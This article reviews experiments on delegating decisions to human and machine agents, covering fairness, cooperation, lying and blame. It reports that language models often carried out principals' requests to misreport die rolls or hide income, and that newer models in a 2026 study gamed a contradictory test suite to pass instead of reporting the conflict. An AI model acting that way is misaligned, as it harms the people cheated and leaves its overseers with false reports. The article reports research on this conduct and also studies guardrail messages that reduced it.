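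A principal's willingness to share £3 or £1 when she is free to decide for herself may depend on what she did in the half hour before, which makes it hard to infer a preference from these choices.

### Bargaining through a delegate

The recipient in a dictator game has to accept whatever he gets. In an ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers part of a sum of money to another, the responder, who can refuse it. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if he refuses, both get nothing. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50%, and responders usually reject offers of around 20%, so a selfish proposer has to consider how low an offer the responder will accept.

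In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let people play this game through delegates. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to or chose to. They gained even though the game was designed to rule out commitment, the usual strategic reason for bargaining through someone else. Commitment works when, for example, a negotiator has no authority to offer more than $2 and so can credibly refuse to, which pressures the other side to accept. Principals could also use pay to encourage unfair offers, so a low offer in this setting might reflect what the principal wanted and paid for, rather than an agent's guess.

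They found that when a responder used a delegate and the proposer couldn't observe it, the responder's share fell, because people thought delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers. So the side that uses an agent doesn't always gain from it, and beliefs about how agents behave can change an offer before any agent acts.

Optional delegation does not always protect the weaker side either. According to Ezquerra Guerra, a 2015 bargaining experiment by Choy, Hamman, King and Weber found that unfair outcomes were more likely when delegation was optional than when it was compulsory. In her own dictator games, they were less likely when it was optional. The results may differ because responders in the bargaining experiment could reject offers, or because of other differences between the two designs.

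### Instructing a machine in advance

In all of these experiments, the agents were people who made their own decisions. A principal who programs a machine has to decide in advance what it will do. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) considered two opposing predictions about how this would affect her fairness. A machine puts some distance between the principal and the other person, and people often treat others less fairly at a distance. But she also has to find a rule that makes sense in every situation that could arise, which may lead her to fall back on a social norm such as an even split.

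The second prediction draws on the strategy method, which economists use to learn more from each participant. Normally, an experimenter might offer Anna $2 out of $10 and see whether she accepts. With the strategy method, she states beforehand whether she would accept $1, $2, $3 and so on. Once she has said that she would refuse $2, she can hardly accept $1 without noticing the inconsistency. A meta-analysis that de Melo and colleagues cite found that under this method, proposers in ultimatum games offered more and responders were more likely to reject unfair offers. The effect may be specific to some games, since Brandts and Charness found no difference between the strategy method and direct play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

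de Melo and colleagues ran four experiments in which people acted either directly or through a machine. They used the ultimatum game, a negotiation task and the impunity game. The impunity game is like the ultimatum game except that a proposer keeps her share even if the responder rejects the offer, so she can't lose anything by offering too little. Overall, people acted more fairly when they programmed a machine than when they dealt with the other person themselves. They also acted less fairly towards someone whom a machine represented. Acting through a machine and facing one therefore had opposite effects.

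The researchers count both making equal offers and refusing unequal ones as fair, so fairness in these experiments is not quite the same as generosity. If Anna programs a machine to reject anything below $4, she is using it to enforce a norm for her own benefit, and when it rejects $3, both players get nothing. This has little in common with sharing more in a dictator game, where the recipient can only gain.

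Other experiments on programmed agents have had mixed results. De Melo and colleagues mention studies in which people's programs made the same decisions as the people themselves, and others in which the programs were less fair. In a negotiation experiment by Grosz and others, people were more demanding through a representative than in person. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that when people programmed an agent, their decisions came closer to those of a player who only maximises money. So asking people to write down a strategy can make them think about norms, but can also make them think harder about how to win.

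The same team later studied situations in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In de Melo, Marsella and Gratch's *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), participants cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove themselves. The researchers' explanation is that a small immediate benefit is less tempting to someone writing a rule for later.

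Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, tested machines in groups that shared a risk of losing their money. Six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reached 120 units by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

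The researchers compared an earlier experiment with 72 people, who had made their own decisions, with several new treatments:

- **Choosing an agent:** 90 people each picked one of five ready-made programs to play for them. Three always paid the same amount, which was 0, 2 or 4 units. The others reacted to what the rest of the group had paid in the previous round. One of these paid only if the others had paid 10 units or less in total, to make up for a shortfall, and the other paid only if they had paid at least 10, to return a favour.
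- **Setting up an agent:** 48 people programmed their own agent. They chose its first payment, a threshold for the payments of the others, and what it should pay when the others were above, at or below that threshold.
- **Playing alongside agents:** 48 people made their own decisions in groups of three humans and three programs. The programs came from successful groups in the treatment where people had set up their own.

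More groups reached the target when agents played, whether people used ready-made programs or set up their own. The choice of five ready-made programs might have pushed people towards contributing, since only one never paid anything, but people who set up their own agent had hundreds of possible combinations to choose from. The benefit was smaller in mixed groups of humans and agents, where participants tended to assume that the agents contributed less.

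The evidence is promising but limited. Only 15 groups had ready-made programs. Only 8 had programs that people had set up, and the pandemic prevented the researchers from adding more. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the new treatments and the earlier one, so the two sets of participants may have differed in other ways. The reported numbers for the three treatments also add up to 186 people, but the stated total is 174.

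A contribution in this game can also be self-interested. If everyone pays 2 units per round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each has a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 units on average. A selfish player does best if the other five cover all 120 units and she keeps her 40, but she can't rely on that. In an earlier experiment that Domingos and colleagues cite, people started to contribute only when the risk of losing everything was high. A principal who picks the program that always pays 2 may therefore be protecting her own money. Domingos and colleagues' experiment shows that agents helped groups to coordinate, but not that they made people care more about others.

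### Why the designs give different results

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What the principal decides | What the agent stands to gain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamman and colleagues | Which agent to keep, round after round | Pay for each principal who chooses him | Recipients get less than from direct givers |
| Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal | Whether to use an agent in each round | Pay for each principal who chooses him | Agents share more than principals who keep the decision |
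| Fershtman and Gneezy | How to use a bargaining delegate | Pay that can reward unfair offers | Proposers keep more |
| de Melo and colleagues (2018) | A rule for all cases, in advance | Nothing | People act more fairly |
| Domingos and colleagues | A program for all ten rounds, once | Nothing | More groups reach the shared target |

In these experiments, people were not consistently selfish when they selected agents or fair when they wrote instructions. Cooperation rose in one treatment by Domingos and colleagues in which people selected a ready-made agent. In the negotiation experiments by Grosz and by Elmalech, people became tougher when they wrote instructions. The experiments also do not show whether machines make people kinder than human agents do, because none of them offers principals both kinds of agent in the same game.

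The agent's incentives probably matter more. Where agents earn money by attracting principals, an agent can profit by giving slightly less than his rival, because principals who prefer to keep more will choose him. No one has to propose keeping everything. The machines in these experiments had no clients to lose, so they followed whatever rule they had. This could change with commercial AI delegates if the companies that sell them compete for users. A company that noticed users leaving after generous decisions would have the same reason as the human agents to give less.

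A related difference is repetition. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, principals could react to the result of each round, so small moves towards selfishness could add up. Participants in Domingos and colleagues' experiment made one decision and then watched. If they had been able to replace their program after every round, some might have abandoned one that paid 4 units as soon as they saw others paying nothing. Instructions can change with experience. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who interacted with an artificial agent often changed their minds, sometimes dramatically, about which negotiating tactics and norms they endorsed.

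The game itself may account for much of the remaining difference. In a dictator game, Anna simply loses every dollar she shares. In the other two games, thinking ahead gives her a selfish reason to share, because a fair offer in an ultimatum game can prevent a rejection and a payment into a common account can save the rest of her money. de Melo and colleagues partly addressed this by including the impunity game, where proposers lose nothing if their offer is rejected. A more direct test would put programmed machines into Hamman and colleagues' market, with the same $10, the same powerless recipient and the same chance to switch after every round. In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues say it is still an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less inclined to cooperate, and they call for experiments with repeated interaction.

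## Lying and cheating through an agent

In the experiments on lying, a principal can profit only if somebody makes a false statement, whereas a principal who keeps all $10 in a dictator game is selfish but breaks no rule and deceives no one. Experiments on lying therefore need to measure what the principal asked for separately from what the agent did, because an agent can refuse a dishonest request or lie without being asked.

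### Human intermediaries

Researchers have mostly studied lying through another person with a sender-receiver game. A sender knows which option is best for a receiver and gives him advice, but she may earn more if he chooses badly. Erat (2013), in *Avoiding lying*, let senders hand the message over to an agent. A significant share did so even though they could have lied themselves, and more did so when the lie would hurt the receiver more. Women used the agent more often than men, especially when the harm was large. Kandul and Kirchkamp (2016), in *Do I care if others lie?*, put the share who delegated in Erat's study at roughly 30%, and add that greater harm made senders more likely to delegate but not more truthful.

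A sender who hands over the message may want the receiver to be lied to, or may just not want to decide. Kandul and Kirchkamp's own experiment, with 204 participants in Jena, gives a better idea of who delegates. Two senders advised a receiver which of five boxes to open. One box held €8 for each sender and one held €4 for the receiver. In some rounds both prizes were in the same box, so honest advice suited everyone. In others they were in different boxes, and the senders gained only by misleading the receiver. Each sender named a box and said whether to send her own message or the other sender's. The computer then picked one of the two senders and followed her choice. Even senders who delegated had to name a box, so the researchers know what those senders would have told the receiver.

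When the prizes were in different boxes, 79% of senders named a false box and 31% delegated. When honest advice suited everyone, 10% still delegated, so some people delegate for reasons unrelated to lying. In the rounds with a conflict of interest, senders who would have told the truth delegated more often (47%) than those who would have lied (27%), although this difference emerged only as the experiment went on.

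Delegating raised the chance of a false message from zero to about 79% for truthful senders and lowered it from 100% to about 79% for liars. If we combine these rates and treat the pairing of senders as random, about 82% of messages would have been false, compared with 79% if everyone had sent her own, an increase of only about 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that senders would have named the same boxes without the option to delegate, but some may have named the honest box because they expected the other sender to lie for them.

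Gawn and Innes (2019), in *Lying through others*, tested whether delegation changes how much people dislike lying itself. They controlled for other reasons to delegate, such as wanting to avoid a decision or caring differently about the payoffs once an agent is involved. Participants were still more willing to lie through a delegate than directly. Gawn and Innes measured how willing people were to lie by each route, whereas the total in Jena also depends on the liars who delegated and sometimes ended up with a true message, so the effect they found is not necessarily larger than the one in Jena.

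The evidence conflicts more clearly on how people behave afterwards. Kandul and Kirchkamp let senders share their earnings with a new receiver after each round. Senders who had delegated gave more than those who had lied directly. The researchers had expected the opposite, because an indirect lie should leave less to make up for.

### Rules, training data and a dial

The senders in these games could choose who spoke but could not tell the agent what to say. Principals could give such instructions in the first study by Köbis and colleagues, in which 597 people in the United States did the die-roll task. Some reported the ten rolls themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the others to instruct a machine through rules, training data or the dial. The machines were simple programs that carried out the instructions as described. For example, if a participant wrote a rule to report every 2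 as a 5, the program did so.

One set of training data had only true reports, another had some that were too high, and the third had only 6s. Each set had ten rolls but only five reports, because the researchers wanted some of the uncertainty that comes with delegation and because programmers rarely inspect all of their data. The program then raised new reports by random amounts, based on how much people in an earlier pilot had exaggerated. Someone who picked the set with only 6s would usually get high reports, but not always ten 6s.

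The program converted each of the dial's seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", into a target total between 35 cents (the honest amount) and 60 cents (the maximum). It then changed rolls at random until the reports added up to the target.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest, roughly | 95% interval, machine compulsory | 95% interval, machine optional |
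| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By themselves | Every report matches the roll | 95% | 90 to 98% | 93 to 99% |
| Writing rules | Every rule matches the roll | 75% | 67 to 81% | 67 to 84% |
| Choosing training data | The set with true reports | 50% | 43 to 60% | 37 to 58% |
| Setting a dial | The "maximize accuracy" setting | 15% | 8 to 19% | 10 to 25% |

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75%. They thought that writing a false rule would feel much like telling the lie oneself, yet about five times as many people wrote a false rule as lied themselves. Perhaps it is easier to write one set of rules than to enter false numbers roll after roll. People cheated much less when they had to spell out their instructions than when they used the dial, but still more than when they reported the rolls themselves.

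Part of the gap between the interfaces could come from how the researchers counted. A third of the available training sets were honest, but only a seventh of the dial settings were. If people had set the dial at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, which is almost exactly the observed figure. But their choices were not random, because between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the study. Random choices would have put that share at a sixth. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into categories.

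### When using the machine was optional

People who have to use a machine might behave differently from people who choose to. In a second study with 801 participants, those in the three machine groups could report the rolls themselves if they preferred. About half of each group used the machine, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the training data and the dial would attract more people than the rules. If participants had mainly wanted a comfortable way to cheat, the dial should have been the most popular.

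Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the participants in the first study, as the table shows. But they had chosen to delegate, while the comparison group had no such choice, so the two groups may have differed from the start. It is safer to compare everyone who had the option with everyone who did not. Even if everyone who turned down the machine reported honestly, about 42% of those offered the dial would have cheated, because half of them used it and roughly 85% of those cheated. The same calculation gives at least 26% for training data and 13% for rules, compared with 5% in the group without a machine. So some people who would have reported honestly on their own cheated when they could use a machine.

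Principals who chose an agent based on its past reports also preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### What a dial setting says about the person who chose it

If Anna turns the dial to "maximize profit", we know she wants more money, but it is less clear that she wants to cheat. She may think the experimenters allow every setting on a dial they built, and she may not know what the machine will do. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, Zoe Rahwan says that a log of someone telling an AI system to maximize profit would not show whether this was an innocent goal or a veiled request to cheat. Köbis and colleagues mention a real product with a similar ambiguity, a writing tool that produced specific false claims for reviews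 after users gave it only vague guidance. US regulators took action against the seller.

Köbis and colleagues ran two checks on what participants understood. First, they changed the ends of the dial to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit". The results were similar, so they do not depend on one particular wording. But both versions of the dial mention profit and neither mentions false reports, so participants could still have read the dial innocently. Second, the researchers asked a separate sample what a machine would do after training on each set of examples. The most common answers were correct, but this check did not test how people understood the dial.

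In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested the dial more directly with 788 people, all of whom had to use it. Half saw the original labels, and the other half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating". Within each half, some participants could first try out the settings and see what the machine would report for a sample series of rolls.

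Seeing exactly what the machine would do did not reduce cheating. On a scale from 1 for honest reports to 7 for the maximum, participants with the preview chose 4.28 on average and those without it chose 4.09, which is not a significant difference. Participants with the preview used it, looking at 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 in the other group, and they were better at predicting what the machine would earn for them. Uncertainty about the machine therefore can't explain much of the cheating with the dial.

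Uncertainty does matter for how much a person meant to cheat. Participants generally expected less profit than they got, and those who chose higher settings underestimated it by more. If those predictions were sincere, someone who chose a setting worth 56 pence intended less cheating than the setting produced. Engelmann and colleagues point out that the predictions may have been insincere, because people made them after choosing and might have wanted to justify their choice.

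Changing the labels had a clear effect:

| | "Accuracy" to "profit" | "Honesty" to "cheating" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average setting (1 to 7) | 4.80 | 3.56 |
| Chose fully honest reports | 11% | 30% |
| Chose the highest possible reports | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus | 51p | 46p |

There are two ways to explain this. Some participants may not have realised that the experimenters regarded high settings as dishonest until they saw the word "cheating", in which case results from the original dial overstate how many people were willing to cheat. Or participants may already have known, and the word made it harder to ignore, in which case they were willing to cheat as long as nobody called it cheating. Participants thought it more acceptable to choose a high setting when the label was "profit", which fits both explanations. They reported little guilt with either set of labels.

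Even with the blunt labels, 70% of participants chose a setting above the honest one, compared with the 25% who wrote dishonest rules for Köbis and colleagues, although the two experiments had different participants. The wording on the dial therefore seems to explain only part of the dial's effect. A scale may also make people more likely to compromise. With both sets of labels, a fifth of participants chose the exact middle, and one explained that they wanted a bigger bonus "without straying too far from accuracy". People who write rules can compromise too, but they have to invent each small lie themselves.

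The stakes were also tiny, since participants could gain at most 25 cents or 25 pence by cheating, and the money came from a research budget. Köbis and colleagues note that the die-roll task predicts dishonesty outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport. But that evidence comes from people who report for themselves, so we can't infer from it what a dial setting predicts. Someone who takes an extra 13 pence by leaving a dial in the middle may never consider filing a false tax return. Misunderstanding is a much less plausible excuse for people who chose "maximize cheating" at full strength or wrote out false rules.

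### Requests in ordinary language

People can instruct large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in the same words they would use with a person. This allowed Köbis and colleagues to compare what people ask of human and machine agents. In their third study, each principal did the die-roll task in three ways, in random order. They reported for themselves, wrote an instruction for a human agent and wrote another for a chatbot. Beforehand, they had watched short videos showing what would happen after an honest, a partly dishonest and a fully dishonest instruction.

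Some people openly told the agent to cheat, while others hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant in the later tax study who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." A participant in the die-roll task told the agent to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

About 25% of the instructions were dishonest, judging by the reports that principals said they had expected. GPT-4 classified 26% of the same instructions as dishonest, but human readers classified 40% that way, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Either the human readers were too suspicious of hints, or the principals did not admit what they had hinted at.

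Instructions in ordinary language can be as vague as a dial setting, yet they led to about as much dishonesty as writing rules did. So being able to be vague does not seem to be enough by itself to increase dishonesty. The dial gave participants a ready-made profit setting, whereas in ordinary language they had to come up with the hint themselves.

Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans (p = .12). Neither the human readers nor GPT-4 detected a difference between the two sets of instructions. People do cheat more through AI than when they do the task themselves, but this experiment does not support the claim that they cheat more through AI than through human agents.

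The tax study gave slightly different results. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their earnings. A 35% tax on declared income went to the Red Cross, so anyone who hid income took money from a charity that most participants supported. About 22% of the instructions (307 of 1,390) asked for some under-reporting. On average, principals wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers note that even two percentage points could mean a lot of lost tax.

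Yet outside readers again found no difference between instructions for humans and for machines. The gap appeared only in what principals later said they had intended. The study also excluded 257 of the 993 people recruited for giving instructions that made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. With so many exclusions, a two-point gap is not very reliable.

### How agents carried out the requests

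Köbis and colleagues then gave the die-roll instructions to human agents and to GPT-4. The human agents had a financial reason to obey, because on one randomly drawn instruction they earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the principal had expected. If she expected ten 6s, an agent who reported the real rolls would match only two and earn 10 cents instead of 50.

Human and machine agents nearly always followed honest instructions. When principals asked for full cheating, human agents fully complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. About half of the human agents reported honestly instead, at their own expense. The gap in compliance remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for humans with those meant for machines, so it was not due to how principals had phrased their requests. Agents did not know which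 kind of instructions they had received.

In the die-roll study, 110 of the 780 instructions, about 14 in every 100, asked for full cheating. At these rates of compliance, 100 instructions would produce about 6 fully false sets of reports with human agents and about 13 with GPT-4. An observer who saw only the reports might conclude that people who use machines are twice as dishonest as people who use human agents, even though the principals wanted the same thing in both cases.

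In the tax study, 869 people acted as agents. They complied fully with 26% of the requests to declare nothing, while GPT-4 complied with 61%. But the rest of their responses differed too:

| Response to a request to declare no income | Human agents | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared all of it | 35% | 35% |
| Declared part of it | 39% | 4% |
| Declared none of it | 26% | 61% |

GPT-4 declared the full income as often as the human agents did. It fully complied more often because humans frequently hid only part of the income. The claim that machines obey dishonest requests more often than people therefore holds for full obedience in both tasks, but in the tax task humans and GPT-4 each helped hide at least some income in 65% of cases. When principals asked for only partial cheating in this task, most agents of both kinds declared everything.

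After trying all three ways of doing the task, 74% of principals in each study said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This counts against the idea that people value machines because they make cheating more comfortable, at least for short tasks with little money at stake.

### Guardrail messages

In a further test of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The first three complied even though their developers had already given them guardrails, which are safeguards meant to stop a model from doing something harmful. GPT-4's figure is a little higher than before because this test used only instructions written for machines and took the median of several answers.

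Köbis and colleagues tested three messages to the model. One was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. Another said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each message either in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model standing instructions that users cannot see, or at the end of the principal's instruction.

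Each of the six combinations made GPT-4 report honestly in most cases. The three newer models usually kept cheating, except when the ban came at the end of the principal's instruction. In the tax task, models complied less often to begin with, perhaps because they had learned that people take tax evasion seriously. The ban at the end of the instruction again worked best. The other messages also led to mostly honest reports in that position, except with Llama 3.3. A specific reminder in the system prompt made no detectable difference.

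The researchers do not find this encouraging, since a user who wants to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it, and nobody can write a separate ban for every possible task. Software can solve the first problem by adding the sentence automatically, as it did in the experiment. The second problem is more serious for a general assistant than for a specialised product. The maker of tax software knows that its users will report income and can ban false figures in advance, whereas the maker of a general chatbot would have to anticipate every form that users might fill in.

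### Newer models

These compliance rates come from versions of GPT-4 dating from 2023 and other models from 2024. Developers have released several generations since, so the rates should not be taken as estimates for the systems people use in 2026. We also can't assume that newer models refuse more often, because the oldest of the four responded best to the guardrail messages. The findings about dials, training data and rules are less affected by the models' age, since they concern what people ask for and did not involve a language model.

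*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a situation where nobody asked them to cheat. The models had to write code to a specification and were told that the work would be accepted when it passed all the tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a model could not satisfy both. Five models usually cheated to pass, in 88% of runs overall. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" because it could not change them.

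The researchers then added one sentence stating which requirement took priority. In 280 runs with this sentence, no model cheated, and in all but one the model left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. The experiment did not test how often the same models would obey a user who openly asked for a false report. It is closer to the dial, where the principal names a goal and the machine works out how to reach it. The cheating in the earlier runs came from how the models interpreted an unclear instruction, so it does not show that the person who wrote the instruction wanted them to cheat.

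## Why responsibility changes behaviour

People who act through an agent may feel less responsible for the result, and others may hold them less responsible too. Responsibility can matter to the person delegating in several ways. Suppose Anna gives a stranger $3 when she decides herself, but then keeps an agent who gives nothing on her behalf. She may hope that others won't punish her or think badly of her. She may want the money without seeing herself as selfish. She may feel that the decision was partly the agent's. Or she may have misjudged what the agent would do.

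These explanations often predict the same behaviour, but each makes a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What using an agent changes | Prediction that sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escaping punishment | Other people blame the agent and go easier on the principal | She delegates more once others have the power to punish her |
| Protecting self-image | She can get the money without seeing herself as someone who took it | She gives up money or free information to avoid an openly selfish choice, even if nobody else could find out |
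| Sharing causal responsibility | Someone else's free choice also contributes to the result | She is more selfish when another person could have prevented the result, but not when the agent has no choice |
| Not knowing what the agent will do | She expects him to share more than he does | She gives as much as before once she can see what he will do |

Sharing causal responsibility is close to what the economist Ernesto Reuben calls diffusion of responsibility, a fall in the discomfort a person feels when acting antisocially. His definition would also cover a person who protects her self-image, so shared responsibility and self-image need separate tests. Someone who could find out what the agent will do but prefers not to look is also protecting her self-image, whereas someone who looks and guesses wrong has made a mistake.

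### Punishment for those who delegate

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a principal, a possible agent and two recipients. The principal could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for herself and the agent and 1 for each recipient. In some treatments, she could instead leave this choice to the agent, who could not refuse. He had the same financial interest as she did, so she had no need to select or instruct him. In treatments with punishment, one recipient could then spend a point to take up to seven from the other players.

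The table shows how many points recipients took, on average, after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the principal | Taken from the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The principal chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The principal delegated and the agent chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The principal could only be fair or delegate, and the agent chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The principal delegated to a die, which picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

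Delegating to another person reduced the principal's punishment by about 70%, and most of the blame moved to the agent. Principals seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when recipients could not. Of the four explanations, only the wish to escape punishment predicts this increase.

Delegating also gave principals a higher expected payoff. Since 40% of the agents chose the unfair split, a principal who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or about 5.93 points, compared with 4.73 if she chose the unfair split herself and 4.80 if she chose the fair one. When 96 other students played ten rounds, recipients did not learn to punish delegating principals more, and the share of principals who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

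But the option to delegate hardly changed how often recipients got an unfair split. With punishment, 38% of splits were unfair when principals had to decide for themselves and 39% when they could delegate. Most agents chose the fair split, so a principal who delegated was taking a gamble, and her choice doesn't show that she wanted the unfair result.

To explain whom recipients punished, Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility. Each player's share of the responsibility equals their share of any increase in the probability of an unfair split after the game starts. In a separate session, 32 people guessed how others had played. On average, they thought that 49% of principals delegated, that 38% of those who didn't chose the unfair split, and that 34% of agents chose it. The initial probability of an unfair split is then 0.51 × 0.38 + 0.49 × 0.34, or about 36%. Delegating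 lowers it to 34%, so by this measure a principal who delegates is not responsible for an unfair split. An agent who then chooses that split raises the probability from 34% to 100% and is fully responsible.

The calculation gives a different result when the principal can't choose the unfair split herself. In that version, people guessed that 62% of principals delegated and that 39% of agents were unfair, so the initial probability of an unfair split is only 24%. Delegating raises it to 39%, and the agent's choice raises it to 100%. The principal accounts for 15 points of the 76-point increase, or about 20% of the responsibility.

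The responsibility measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 29% for a measure based on intentions and 21% for one based only on how unequal the result was. But it understates how much recipients still blamed principals who delegated. When Bartling and Fischbacher averaged over each person's guesses, a delegating principal in the main version had 2% of the responsibility. Recipients nevertheless took nearly a third as many points from her as from a principal who had chosen the unfair split herself.

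The agent in that experiment had a real choice, but the intermediaries in Coffman's (2011) *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* sometimes had none. The first player could divide $10 with a recipient, or set a price and sell the right to divide it to a third player, the intermediary. A fourth player then decided how much of the first player's earnings to take away. If the first player sold the right for $10, the intermediary had nothing left to share and the recipient got nothing, just as if the first player had kept all the money. Yet the fourth player took away an average of $4.30 for selling at that price, compared with $5.22 for keeping the money.

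The 18% reduction is much smaller than the 70% in Zurich, and it depended on how selfish the first player had been. If she made only $5, she was punished about equally for either route. The reduction also came from only 28 of the 64 participants, who punished the direct route more harshly more often than they did the opposite. In a related game about taking money, using a third party made no significant difference to the punishment ($3.67 against $4.08 for a profit of $10). In another version with 24 participants, the indirect route again drew less punishment when the first player made $10, but not when she made $8 or less. An intermediary with no discretion therefore seems to offer some protection from punishment, but not reliably.

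*Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary* examines a similar case, in which delegating rules out a fair result. Dictators who chose selfishly through an intermediary were still punished less and earned more than those who did so directly, while the intermediary was punished more. This is hard to reconcile with the responsibility measure. A dictator who delegates to an intermediary who can't be fair makes the unfair result certain, so by that measure she should take all the blame. Some punishers apparently react to whoever acts last, even if that person could not have changed anything. Coffman similarly concludes that people judge an act more by its direct consequences than by its overall fairness.

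He also found that people get less credit for generosity when it is indirect. In one part of the study, he described the same gift either as buying mosquito nets for pregnant women in Kenya or as giving money to a charity so that it could buy them. So a principal has a reason to make the gift herself if she wants to look generous, and to use an agent if she wants to keep the money.

### Excuses when nobody can punish

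Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, studied generosity in a dictator game. In the baseline, the dictator chose between a fair split, with 5 for each person, and an unfair one, with 6 for herself and 1 for the recipient. About 74% chose the fair split. Generosity fell significantly when the researchers added what they call moral wiggle room, features of a situation that let a person act selfishly without clearly being responsible for the result. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (Van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) summarises the overall effect as halving the number of people who gave.

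In the treatment with hidden payoffs, dictators could avoid learning how their choice would affect the recipient, at no cost. Only a dictator who cares about the recipient has a reason to want this information. Many dictators stayed ignorant, and fair choices became less common. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result with a double-blind design, which keeps even the experimenters from knowing who chose what, so fear of other people's opinion is unlikely to explain it. Concern for self-image fits better, because a dictator who doesn't look can take the larger amount and still tell herself that it may have done no harm.

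Another treatment had two dictators, and the recipient got the unfair split only if both chose it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) compares this to two people ordering ice cream, who both get vanilla unless both ask for chocolate. Either dictator could therefore guarantee the fair split, and a dictator's choice mattered only if the other chose unfairly. She then faced almost the same trade as in the baseline, with 1 more for herself and 4 less for the recipient, except that her selfishness would also benefit the other dictator. Someone who weighs only the results has little reason to act differently than in the baseline, but she can now share the blame. This treatment is the closest to a test of shared causal responsibility.

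In the treatment with a possible cut-off, a computer chose for any dictator who took too long, and was equally likely to pick either split. The recipient could not tell who had made the choice. According to van der Weele and colleagues, the computer cut off 7 of the 29 dictators. Of the 22 who decided in time, 10 (45%) chose the fair split, compared with 74% in the baseline. Even if all 7 dictators who ran out of time had wanted to be fair, the share would have been only 59%, although these groups are small.

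Those seven dictators waited, which suits neither a selfish person nor a fair one. A selfish person should quickly take the 6, because waiting pays the dictator only 5.5 on average, and a fair person should quickly choose 5 for each. Dictators had ample time, and in a later experiment with a similar timer, the computer made only 2 of 256 decisions, so the seven probably did not just react slowly. Waiting makes sense for someone who would like the 6 but doesn't want to be the one who takes it, and who will give up half a unit on average to avoid that. The 12 who chose the unfair split in time knew they had chosen it, but they could hide this from the recipient. Dana and colleagues therefore conclude that people dislike appearing unfair "either to themselves or others".

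Their subtitle calls the preference for fairness illusory, but excuses don't weaken every kind of decent behaviour. Van der Weele and colleagues used the cut-off in a trust game, in which one player could send money to another and the experimenters tripled it. The second player then either returned a fixed part, leaving both with equal amounts, or kept everything. The possibility of a cut-off didn't significantly change how many people returned the money (p = .85 after a small transfer and .59 after a large one). It also made no difference in a game in which the first player could take money and the second could pay to punish him.

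With only 64 people deciding in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as in the dictator game. People may therefore be less willing to use an excuse when they owe the other person something. In most of the delegation experiments, the principal deals with strangers who have done nothing for her, so the results may overstate how much using an agent would change her behaviour towards a colleague or a friend.

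### The explanations and the earlier experiments

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that giving fell when principals hired agents. The wish to escape punishment can't explain this, because recipients had no way to retaliate. It also does little to explain cheating in the die-roll studies by Köbis and colleagues, where no player lost money to the cheaters. Participants may have worried about what the experimenters would think, but using an agent offers little protection from their judgement, since the experimenters can see which agent a principal picks and what she tells it.

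Principals' ignorance of what their agents will do does not explain these results well either. In Hamman and colleagues' experiment, giving fell even faster when agents announced their intentions. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, letting principals preview the machine's reports did not reduce cheating.

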